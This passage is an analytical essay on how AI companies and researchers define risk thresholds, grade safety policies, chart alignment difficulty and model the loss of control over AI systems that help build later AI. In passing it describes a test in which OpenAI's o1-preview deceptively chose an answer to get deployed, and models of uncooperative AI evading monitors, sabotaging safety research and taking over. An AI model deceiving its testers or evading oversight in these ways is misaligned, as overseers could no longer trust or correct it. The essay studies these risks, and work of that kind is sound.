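Caputo and colleagues would define the tiers by risk instead. A company would estimate the chance and severity of each harm, then place the model in a tier with specified safeguards. In their example, society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. Each safeguard would also have an estimated effect, so a company could choose the cheapest combination that brought the model down to an acceptable tier.

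They suggest starting with cyberattacks, because victims already report many incidents and small attacks will probably come before large ones. But Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimates showed that even there, the choice of experts can change the result more than tenfold. If the tiers were a factor of ten apart, that could move a model by a whole tier. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers for such errors, with larger buffers at higher tiers. A large enough buffer, though, would put most of the powerful models in the top tier, so the tiers would no longer separate them.

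The proposal also helps least with loss of control, where Caputo and colleagues concede that severity is hard to estimate. If companies can't estimate it numerically, they would define tiers by scenarios, such as how much of a harmful chain of events has already happened. If that is impossible too, they would go back to tiers based on capability.

### Safeguards for the highest levels

Companies describe their safeguards in most detail for abilities their models already have. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 policy, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. Google DeepMind says it may choose specific measures only once a model reaches a capability level, because it can't always anticipate what will work. For its higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that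 its model won't cause a catastrophe, and lists measures this would probably require.

There are good reasons to leave safeguards unspecified. Anthropic found that a fixed list of controls for future models was "overly rigid", and a company that chose safeguards in 2023 for its 2026 models would have got many of them wrong. But a threshold without a specified safeguard is closer to a promise to reconsider the question later. It does poorly on the test of whether a different entry would change what anyone does, because nobody outside the company can predict what the entry will lead to.

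Companies may also be unable to achieve some of the measures. For models that could help develop novel weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but doesn't promise to achieve it alone. Caputo and colleagues are stricter, writing that if attackers can remove or get round the safeguards, an extremely capable model may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever the company does, and the company should not release it.

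Automated AI research is harder still, because the danger may arise inside the company before any release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz approves of the measures Anthropic plans at this threshold, which include logging all important development work and checking models for dangerous goals. But he argues that they don't address the central danger, which is that AI systems could improve themselves so fast that people can no longer understand or control them.

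### Setting a threshold before estimating the risk

Developers can accept much of this and still defend thresholds as the best available tool. A company can test whether a model discovers unknown software flaws by giving it software to attack, but it can't know how many criminals will use the model until they do. Caputo and colleagues grant that ability tests are fairly simple and avoid the extra uncertainty of estimating likelihood and severity. To set a threshold, a company only has to judge that a model with a given ability would be dangerous enough to justify the safeguards.

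OpenAI's Astra model is the best example of why it helps to define tiers early. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the highest levels. When Astra came near them 32 months later, staff already had a definition to compare it with and a reason to stop work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in part of the company's training, prompted by the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident. The company also said it would revise the framework.

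However, the definition of Critical had changed. According to Collman and colleagues, the 2023 version required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The current version requires this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to satisfy. Astra might not have counted as Critical under the original wording, so a threshold that a company sets early is useful mainly as a provisional version.

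Bowman warned that a badly drafted policy can be too lax and expose people to unacceptable risks, or can force a clearly unnecessary pause, which is expensive and damages the company's credibility. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

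The developers' case is also incomplete, because it covers the decision to add safeguards but not the decision that those safeguards are enough. The last step of Google DeepMind's procedure is to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new Tracked levels but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgment. Thresholds therefore let a company postpone estimating the risk, but it needs at least a rough estimate before it releases a dangerous model.

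### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and it has revised its thresholds repeatedly as its models approached them.

| Version | Main changes to levels and thresholds |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | AI Safety Levels apply to both models and safeguards. Anthropic commits to pausing if its safeguards fall behind. |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The levels apply only to safeguards, and separate capability thresholds trigger them. Anthropic must argue that a model is far from a threshold, and no longer relies on tests chosen in advance. |
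| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic divides the AI research threshold in two and stops promising to define tests for the next level in advance. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic drops the pause commitment and the levels for future models. It adds Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Anthropic redefines automated research twice and novel weapons once. |

#### The pause commitment

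The old commitment was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Collman and colleagues add that Anthropic removed a promise to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause.

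Anthropic's main reason for the 2026 rewrite was that it can't control the total risk alone. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. He also stressed how much work the ASL-3 safeguards had taken, and argued that no one could yet meet the highest security standards.

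A second reason applies to any system of tiers. If crossing a threshold triggers very burdensome safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. Removing these consequences should help the company assess its model more honestly, but it also removes much of the reason for having a threshold.

Critics thought the change gave up too much. Mowshowitz argues that the levels were meant to bind Anthropic, so that it would have to keep its promise or admit to breaking it. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a good argument and judges for itself whether it has given one. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company won't keep, and they value the Risk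 Reports. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Mowshowitz points out that this leaves out the situation he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to one.

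#### The thresholds that kept moving

The research threshold shows how hard it is to state an ability precisely. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic was finding it difficult to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, which a model would reach if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

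Readers could take this to mean doubling either the speed of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the speed. The two can differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. If more productive researchers doubled only the rate of efficiency gains, effective scale would be multiplied by 3 × 9 = 27, well short of the threshold.

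In July Anthropic also considered a case in which progress would have slowed to half its usual speed, perhaps because of a chip shortage, but AI researchers doubled it again. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because the overall speed would be unchanged and there might be no reason to expect further acceleration. This is defensible, but it makes the threshold depend partly on the company's circumstances. The same model could cross it at a company with plenty of chips but not at one that is running short. Models now also cross the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

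In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. Since May it has covered models that can replace one of the world's few leading specialists, for weapons with consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse. The new version requires less harm but more ability, so it is unclear whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach. Comparing two models' results under this heading requires checking which version Anthropic was using.

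### SaferAI's grades

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of these policies for the research organisation SaferAI. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 54%.

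| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

The grades are a quasi-quantitative framework, and they do only moderately well on the test of order and size. The researchers gave the four areas equal weight. If governance counted half as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead with 33% to Anthropic's 32%. The gap between 34% and 8% is more likely to survive such changes. But these percentages are calculated from marks that are only ordinal, since 25% stands for "partially addressed" and 50% for "moderately addressed". The grades also don't rank companies by danger, because a company with a poor policy and weak models may pose far less risk than one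 with a good policy and powerful models.

People may interpret the grades differently depending on how much they read. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 marks, so a careful reader can see what each mark means. Someone who sees only "34%" might think Anthropic controls a third of its risks. Another group, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The two groups measured different things, because SaferAI looked only at written commitments.

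Anyone can check whether a mark is right by comparing it with the policy, but it is much harder to show that a higher grade means a safer company. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good or whether the company kept it. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on it, despite having committed to share its test results. The benchmark also comes from work by SaferAI's own researchers, who disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

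No decision depends on the overall grade, so changing it would affect little except a company's reputation. The individual marks are more useful because a board can respond to the finding that most companies' policies don't mention an executive in charge of risk, but can't do much with an overall grade of 18%. Anthropic's grade is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped the pause commitment.

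Thresholds let companies put off deciding how much risk they would accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining that level, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An outsider may be able to check that a company added safeguards when its model crossed a threshold, but not whether those safeguards met the company's own standard for acceptable risk.

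## Phase diagrams and other illustrative charts

People who doubt that anyone can quantify the danger from AI sometimes chart possible futures instead. Some of these charts resemble phase diagrams, whose axes are conditions and whose regions show which outcome those conditions produce. The term comes from physics, where the diagrams are based on measurements.

### The phase diagram of water

The axes of water's phase diagram are temperature and pressure, and its regions are ice, liquid and vapour. Experimenters found the boundaries by changing temperature and pressure and recording when water froze, melted or boiled. For example, water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at about 90 °C on a mountain 3,000 metres high, where the air pressure is lower.

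Physicists can also derive the slope of the boundary between liquid and vapour:

dP/dT = L/(T × Δv)

Here P is pressure, T is absolute temperature, L is the heat needed to vaporise a kilogram of water, and Δv is the resulting increase in volume. At 100 °C, L is 2.26 million joules, T is 373 kelvin and Δv is 1.67 cubic metres, so the slope is about 3,600 pascals per degree, which matches experimental measurements.

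Anyone with a thermometer and a pressure gauge can find their position on a temperature-pressure phase diagram and check whether it predicts what they see. Most charts of AI futures have hand-drawn boundaries and no units on their axes. Such a chart can help explain an idea, but nobody can measure where the world is on it, and the size of a region is not evidence of anything.

### How hard alignment might be

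In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a chart of how hard it might be to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The axis runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". P vs. NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The chart shows how likely people with different views consider each level of difficulty.

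Readers disagree about what the axis measures. In the discussion of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one commenter took it to mean total effort and suggested replacing the labels with person-hours. Others took "steam engine" to describe a kind of problem that engineers can solve by testing and fixing, without having to succeed at the first attempt.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries the first reading, using rough estimates from AI models and, for P vs. NP, the author's own guess at how much of the work remains.

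| Label | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine (safety work only) | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo, with the earlier work on rockets | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P vs. NP | 6,000–60,000 |

If the axis measured effort, P vs. NP would be near the steam engine and far below Apollo. The essay concludes that beyond Apollo the axis measures how much a problem needs a new way of thinking that money can't easily buy. Two people who place alignment at the same point may therefore not actually agree, so the chart does poorly on the test of whether different people read it the same way.

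The chart can still help people state a disagreement. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) accepts that alignment would fall in the easy part of the chart if developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they can readily detect. But he argues that the evidence so far doesn't rule out Apollo-level difficulty, because developers have yet to face the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than themselves. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly told Transformer (*No, alignment isn't solved*) that the work was still "on easy mode". If they are right, success with today's models is weak evidence about how hard alignment is.

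#### Martin's ten levels

Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) replaces Olah's labels with a list of techniques. Each level is defined by the techniques that would be enough to align AI capable of transforming the world.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding plainly bad goals |
| 2 | Training on human feedback |
| 3 | Adding feedback from AI systems |
| 4 | Methods that help people oversee work they couldn't judge alone |
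| 5 | The same, improved by AI research assistants |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory of how models generalise, worked out in advance |
| 9 | Abandoning deep learning, the basis of current AI |
| 10 | Nothing |

This scale is much clearer than "Apollo", but Martin points out that it is still ordinal. He suspects there are big jumps from level 5 to 6 and from level 7 to 8. The levels rank techniques by how many problems they would solve, which may differ from how hard they are to invent. For example, tools for inspecting a model's workings might be easier to develop than the oversight methods two levels below them.

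The level matters for policy because better training on human feedback would solve the problem at level 2, but at level 8 it would make a dangerous system look safe and help to sell it. The scale makes it easy to see why people who place the problem at different levels can disagree about whether a piece of research helps or harms.

Finding the right level is harder. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), describes what people might observe at each level. Suppose an official asks an AI system whether a policy will raise the budget deficit, and nobody can check the answer for years. At level 4, the system might give the answer the official wants to hear, because it seeks only immediate approval. At level 6, a system with secret long-term goals would tell the truth because someone would eventually discover a lie, so the more dangerous system would behave better in this test.

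The follow-up also discusses a real test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. Testers told it to pursue a goal above all else, and it chose an answer that would get it deployed so that it could pursue the goal later. Its long-term planning fits level 6, but the fact that better oversight could have caught its deception fits level 4. The testers had set up the situation to provoke such behaviour, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible but is weak evidence about the level of difficulty.

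### The capability frontier and the safety range

Carlsmith, whose six-step estimate of AI risk came out in 2021, later drew a chart of a developer's progress. It has one axis, showing how powerful an AI system is, with two points marked on it. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far. The top of the safety range is the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

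Safety research helps by extending the range, evaluation by showing where the range and the frontier are, and restraint by holding the frontier back. The chart shows that these can partly replace one another, since a developer that can't extend the range can still slow down.

In a footnote, Carlsmith calls the chart "just illustrative" and says that someone who thinks AI is safe by default might not draw a limit at all. In another, he lists what the chart leaves out, including the different severities of harm and the many dimensions of capability, which companies' capability tiers also tend to simplify.

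The chart's main point is also true by definition. The safety range contains the systems that a developer can build safely, so going beyond it is unsafe. Evidence could show that someone had drawn the limit in the wrong place, but Carlsmith makes no claim about where it is.

#### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another writer on alignment, raised a deeper problem in response to a later essay in Carlsmith's series. That essay used the chart to argue for using AI to work on AI safety, and sorted the objections into three groups: people might fail to evaluate the AI's work, the AI might sabotage safety research in particular, or it might have dangerous opportunities to seize power. Wentworth thought these categories described the debate well, but that the debate reflects social dynamics and is only loosely connected to how future AI systems will fail.

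Wentworth also questioned the safety range because its meaning was ambiguous. Its limit could be the most capable system a company could safely deploy if it did everything right, the most capable it could safely deploy given the usual coordination failures inside a company, or the most capable it will in fact deploy without disaster. Suppose these limits are 80, 65 and 50 on an imaginary scale, and the company's frontier is at 60. The company is inside the range on the first two definitions and outside it on the third.

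Even with one definition, the two quantities may not be a natural way to divide up the problem. Separating them would make sense if they were mostly independent, or if most measures affected only one of them, but Wentworth doubted both. For instance, training a model to follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful. If that raises the frontier and the limit by ten points each, the developer has made progress on both but is no further from danger.

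Carlsmith accepted that the series might be too tied to the existing debate, but asked what important considerations the list of objections had missed. He replied that he had tried more complicated schemes and preferred this one because it was simpler. It seemed natural to him that risk rises with capability and that safety has to keep up.

Carlsmith's defence is reasonable for a chart that introduces an argument, and Wentworth granted that describing the debate can help people communicate. The objection matters more when someone uses the chart to plan. Carlsmith's later essay added a "sweet spot" where AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety but unable to overpower humanity. On a chart, the sweet spot is a band with a visible width, but Carlsmith says it may not exist, or developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit.

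### Subtracting control from capability

A formula can make a similar picture look more exact than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability–control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is people's ability to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems, both at time t. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is only conceptual shorthand. Rescaling two unrelated scores to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, and the choice of scale could change both the size of the gap and how fast it seems to grow.

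In a hypothetical example, three measures of an AI system change over a year. Its pass rate on a set of tests rises from 40% to 60%, the longest job it can do rises from two hours to eight, and the share of its misbehaviour that monitors catch rises from 50% to 65%.

| Measure of capability | Capability score | Control score | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 100 | 40 → 60 | 50 → 65 | Widens by 5 |
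| Longest job, as a percentage of 100 hours | 2 → 8 | 50 → 65 | Narrows by 9 |

The same year of progress looks dangerous on one measure and reassuring on the other. This error is more basic than false precision, because even the direction of change depends on an arbitrary choice of measure.

Subtraction makes sense when both quantities have the same unit. If an AI system makes 10,000 important decisions a day and its staff can properly review 2,000, the gap is 8,000 unreviewed decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a similar comparison between the time from one important system change to the next and the time people need to assess a change and respond. If a system changes every month and a response takes three months, a company may be running systems that nobody has assessed.

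Even then, the gap doesn't measure the probability of catastrophe, because the company's existing restrictions might already cover the changes and most of the unreviewed decisions might be harmless. Whether the gap widens or narrows also doesn't determine whether it is safe. Sienicki and Sienicki would therefore usually assess each kind of failure separately, since improvements in other safeguards could obscure a missing one in a combined total.

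### A boundary derived from an equation

Someone can derive the boundaries of an AI chart instead of drawing them by writing down how the quantities change. Suppose companies use AI systems to build their next AI systems, and a share u of this work is uncooperative, meaning that it makes later systems harder to oversee. A simple model is

du/dt = l(1 − u) + s·u(1 − u) − r·u

Cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones at rate l. Uncooperative systems spread their traits at rate s, and developers find and repair these systems at rate r. All three rates are per month.

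If there is no accidental production (l = 0), the right-hand side becomes u[s(1 − u) − r]. A very small share then grows if s is greater than r and dies out if s is less than r. On a chart with axes s and r, the line s = r separates these two outcomes. Where s is greater than r, the share settles at 1 − r/s, which is 50% when s = 0.20 and r = 0.10. Epidemiologists use an equation of this form for infections that people can catch again after recovering.

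This boundary follows from the equation, but it disappears if l is above zero. The table shows the share u settles at when r = 0.10.

| Self-propagation, s | l = 0 | l = 0.001 | l = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 0.08 | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 10% | 27% |
| 0.12 | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 50% | 54% |

With l = 0.01, the uncooperative share rises smoothly through s = r, where it settles at about 27%. Leaving out accidental production would give a share of zero there. Far above the old boundary, including it only raises the share from 50% to 54%. A chart is therefore most sensitive to omissions close to a boundary, which is where people most want to use it.

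Without a sharp boundary, someone has to choose how large a share is too large. If the limit is 10% and s = 0.10, developers need a repair rate of at least 0.09 when there is no accidental leak (l = 0), and twice that, 0.18, when l = 0.01.

The assumption about repair matters even more. The equation assumes that developers repair the same fraction of uncooperative work however common it becomes. But cooperative AI systems may do much of the repairing. If the repair rate is proportional to their share, the last term becomes r·u(1 − u). With l = 0.01 and r = 0.10, the uncooperative share then settles at 20% if s is 0.05 and at 50% if s is 0.08, but rises to 100% if s is 0.09 or more. The original equation gave 27% at s = r. Both equations are plausible, so a boundary derived from either one may still be wrong.

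### EleutherAI's model

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a much more detailed model of this kind, in a project directed by David Johnston. It covers the AI labour used to build further AI. Work counts as uncooperative if thorough later audits would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce the same behaviour in later systems.

Written with u for the uncooperative share, the two central equations are

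u′ = γ(F_u/F − u)

F_u = (1 − O_fix) × (k_cu(1 − u) + k_hu·h + k_uu·u)

F_u/F is the uncooperative share of new work, so in the first equation the existing share moves towards it, at a speed γ that depends on how quickly new systems replace old ones. In the second equation, k_cu and k_hu measure leakage, the uncooperative work that cooperative AI and people, respectively, produce by accident. The variable h is the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, and it shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows. k_uu measures self-propagation, or how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. O_fix is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed.

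That fraction also changes as cooperative AI and people improve the monitoring, uncooperative AI develops ways to evade it, and growing automation makes everything harder to watch. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, not the calendar, so it gives the same sequence of events whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

#### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
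| Misbehaviour that companies observe | 2.5% | OpenAI's monitoring of real use and Google DeepMind's simulated tests |
| Fraction of misbehaviour observed | 50% | Weak evidence, which suggests 30–90% |
| Actual uncooperative share today | 5% | 2.5% divided by 50% |
| Leakage | 0.062 | Calculated by assuming that leakage and repair are now in balance |
| Self-propagation | 1 | Assumed equal to that of cooperative work |
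| Evasion's advantage over monitoring | 2 | Judgment, with no strong reason to rule out 10 |
| Speed of repair | 1.27 | Anthropic's audits, in which known misbehaviour halves about every four months |

The observed misbehaviour and the speed of repair have some basis in measurement, but self-propagation, which has a large effect on the result, has almost none. Most of today's misbehaviour does not propagate itself, but EleutherAI treats all of it as if it did because it expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the long-run uncooperative share would be about 1.5%.

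#### The 25% result

With the central values, the share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily calls high-risk. By then developers observe only about a third of misbehaviour, down from half. Halving the leakage would bring the share below 10%, as would monitoring about three times as much or repairing six times as fast.

A small change in the other direction has a much larger effect. In the long run, the equations give an uncooperative share of about 25% if self-propagation is 1, about 35% if it is 1.03, and 100% if it is 1.04. So an increase of between 3% and 4% in self-propagation, which nobody has measured, turns a bad outcome into a complete takeover. In the simple model, a 4% increase in s, from 0.10 to 0.104, raises the share only from 27% to 28%. The results differ because, as uncooperative AI becomes more common, less labour goes into monitoring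 and more into evasion, so developers fix a smaller fraction of the misbehaviour and the uncooperative share rises further.

EleutherAI's online tool has an outcome map that shows the result of each combination of inputs. Of the AI charts here, this is the closest to a phase diagram, because the equations determine the boundaries and anyone can recalculate them. But each map varies only one or two inputs and holds the others at their central values. Changing one of the fixed inputs moves the boundary, so a world that looks safe on one map may be well inside the dangerous region on another.

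The model also works best when cooperative AI is in a large majority. It leaves out things that would matter otherwise, such as uncooperative systems attacking cooperative ones, or people moving resources from AI development to safety after seeing much misbehaviour. EleutherAI therefore regards it as less informative above 10%. Both the 25% result and the jump to 100% are in that range, so they are better read as "above 10%" than as forecasts.

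Johnston doesn't put much weight on the outputs as predictions, mainly because leakage and self-propagation are so poorly understood. That caution is right, and it should extend to the recommendation that developers spend roughly three times as much on safety, which depends on the central values. The advice to prepare to change course quickly is sounder because it holds over a wide range of inputs.

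EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* defends simple models by pointing to epidemic curves and bank stress tests. But epidemiologists can compare their curves with many past outbreaks, and there is no record of AI takeovers. A better argument in the piece is that a model helps people find which inputs they disagree about. Carlsmith's six steps help in the same way.

### Two derived boundaries that disagree

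Economists derive regions from assumptions about incentives. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a race between two developers and finds a "suicide region", conditions under which each developer deploys its AI despite expecting to lose by doing so.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the first developer to deploy spends 20, has a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each developer loses 1,000. Deploying is worth 90 − 20 − 100 = −30. If the rival will deploy anyway, waiting is worth −100, because the developer faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, so deploying is better by 70. If each developer would lose 10,000 instead, the values would be −930 and −1,000, and the difference would still be 70. The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same either way, so a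 larger catastrophe does not deter a developer who expects its rival to deploy.

The result depends on the rival deploying anyway. If each developer would wait as long as the other did, waiting would be worth zero, which is better than −30. Tan cites an earlier model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the developers can cooperate stably if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The boundary differs between the two models because one describes a race already under way and the other describes a choice made before the race starts. A government would have to find out what the developers expect of each other to know which chart to use, and it can't learn that from either model.

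### Finding our position

A model can show which outcomes are possible and which measurements would help tell them apart, but we need those measurements to find our position. For AI, the most readily available measurement is the rate of misbehaviour that companies observe, and today's rate is consistent with two very different situations. If monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, an observed rate of 2.5% means about 5% of AI work is uncooperative. If they catch only 7%, the true share is nearly 40%. EleutherAI considers such poor monitoring unlikely, but its evidence for this is weak.

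Watching how the rate changes would help somewhat. EleutherAI ran its model many times with random inputs from ranges it considered plausible, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10% over the long term in 35% of the runs. The table shows how the 35% figure changes if companies observe misbehaviour at two later points.

| When companies look | Observed rate no higher than today's | Observed rate higher than today's |
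|---|---|---|
| AI contributes as much labour as people | 60% end well | 29% end well |
| AI contributes five times as much | 79% end well | 22% end well |

These percentages describe the model's runs and depend on the ranges the group chose, so they aren't real-world probabilities. The pattern is more useful than the figures. A rising rate is a warning, but a low rate can't show that we are safe, because for every good run the group found a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's rate.

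EleutherAI's best proposal is to test old models with new audits. If each new audit finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier ones missed some. If the results level off, the auditors have probably found nearly all that they are able to recognise, and can estimate how much the original audit missed. In Anthropic's published results, newer audits tend to give the same model a worse score, so the results haven't levelled off yet. Part of the increase could come from false alarms, so auditors would need to check a sample of the new findings by hand. Companies would have to keep their old models, audits and records of use, and the estimates would always describe a model that newer ones had already replaced.

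## What shared categories do for coordination

Companies and governments may have to agree on when to slow AI development long before anyone can measure how close they are to a catastrophe. A crude category can help them agree because they all use it. A legal drinking age of 18 is a poor measure of maturity, but every shopkeeper can apply it. If each shop devised its own maturity test, some of the tests might be more accurate, but teenagers would buy alcohol from the shop with the easiest one.

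### One test for two companies

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something specific if a certain condition holds. Two AI companies might each promise to delay their next model if tests show that such models are dangerous, as long as the other company does the same. They can agree on this more easily before the tests, when neither knows how much it stands to lose from the results. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends deciding in advance what an evaluation can trigger, such as stronger safeguards, a withheld release or a halt to development.

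The commitment is fragile if the companies use different tests. The table shows how much one company would value each outcome, on a made-up scale.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company delays** | 10 | −10 |
| **Company releases** | 8 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival delays, delaying is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) and releasing is worth 8p + 2(1 − p), so delaying is better only if p is above 6/7, or about 86%. Suppose the company's test shows danger and its rival will keep its promise. The company does better to release if the rival uses a different test that agrees with the company's 80% of the time, but to delay if both use one cruder test that gives them the same result 95% of the time. The cruder test can therefore be a better basis for the promise even if it makes more mistakes about danger, although both companies will then make the same mistakes.

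Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause on its own, but it still has commitments that depend on its rivals. According to Williams and Freund, it promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can match them at a similar cost. Without a shared measure of effectiveness, Anthropic has to judge for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are more effective.

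### Focal points

Countries have no common authority to choose a line for them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) explains that people can still settle on one by looking for a focal point, an option that each person expects the others to expect.

Schelling tested the idea informally on people he knew or could recruit. In one problem, two commanders each wanted as much land as possible but wanted to avoid a fight. Without communicating, each had to draw a line on a map for their troops to occupy. Twenty-eight players drew it exactly along the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines. The river was the only feature of its kind on the map, though it wasn't an especially fair boundary.

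Extra detail can weaken a focal point. When Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax, most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most split the tax equally. An AI threshold based on a dozen factors might track danger better than a simple one, but people would find it harder to guess how others would apply it.

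Schelling also argued that tacit agreements need a difference in kind, because a difference of degree gives nobody a reason to stop at one point rather than the next. In the Second World War, the two sides kept to "no gas", since a limit of "some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom.

A line of this kind can hold even if it doesn't follow the danger closely. Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, points out that by about 1960 nuclear weapons could be smaller than the largest conventional bombs. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, had already called the distinction between them false and wanted to break it down. Yet no country used a nuclear weapon in war in the sixty years after 1945. Schelling gives much of the credit to the taboo, though he allows that luck may have played a part. He also warns that people who dislike such a line may cross it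 where little is at stake, to make later crossings easier.

Limits on training compute are weaker focal points than "no nuclear weapons". A limit of 10^26 operations is easier to agree on because it is a round number, but a model trained with slightly more is much like one trained with slightly less. The next power of ten is just as round, so a company that has passed 10^26 can propose stopping at 10^27 instead.

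### Games with a shared catastrophe

The best evidence on whether people can coordinate to avoid a disaster comes from laboratory games about climate change. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips to avoid catastrophe, every player lost €15.

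Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had contributed. Before contributing, all players suggested a target and made a non-binding pledge.

| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
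| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145–155, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the catastrophe. With a range of 140–160, all ten groups suffered it.

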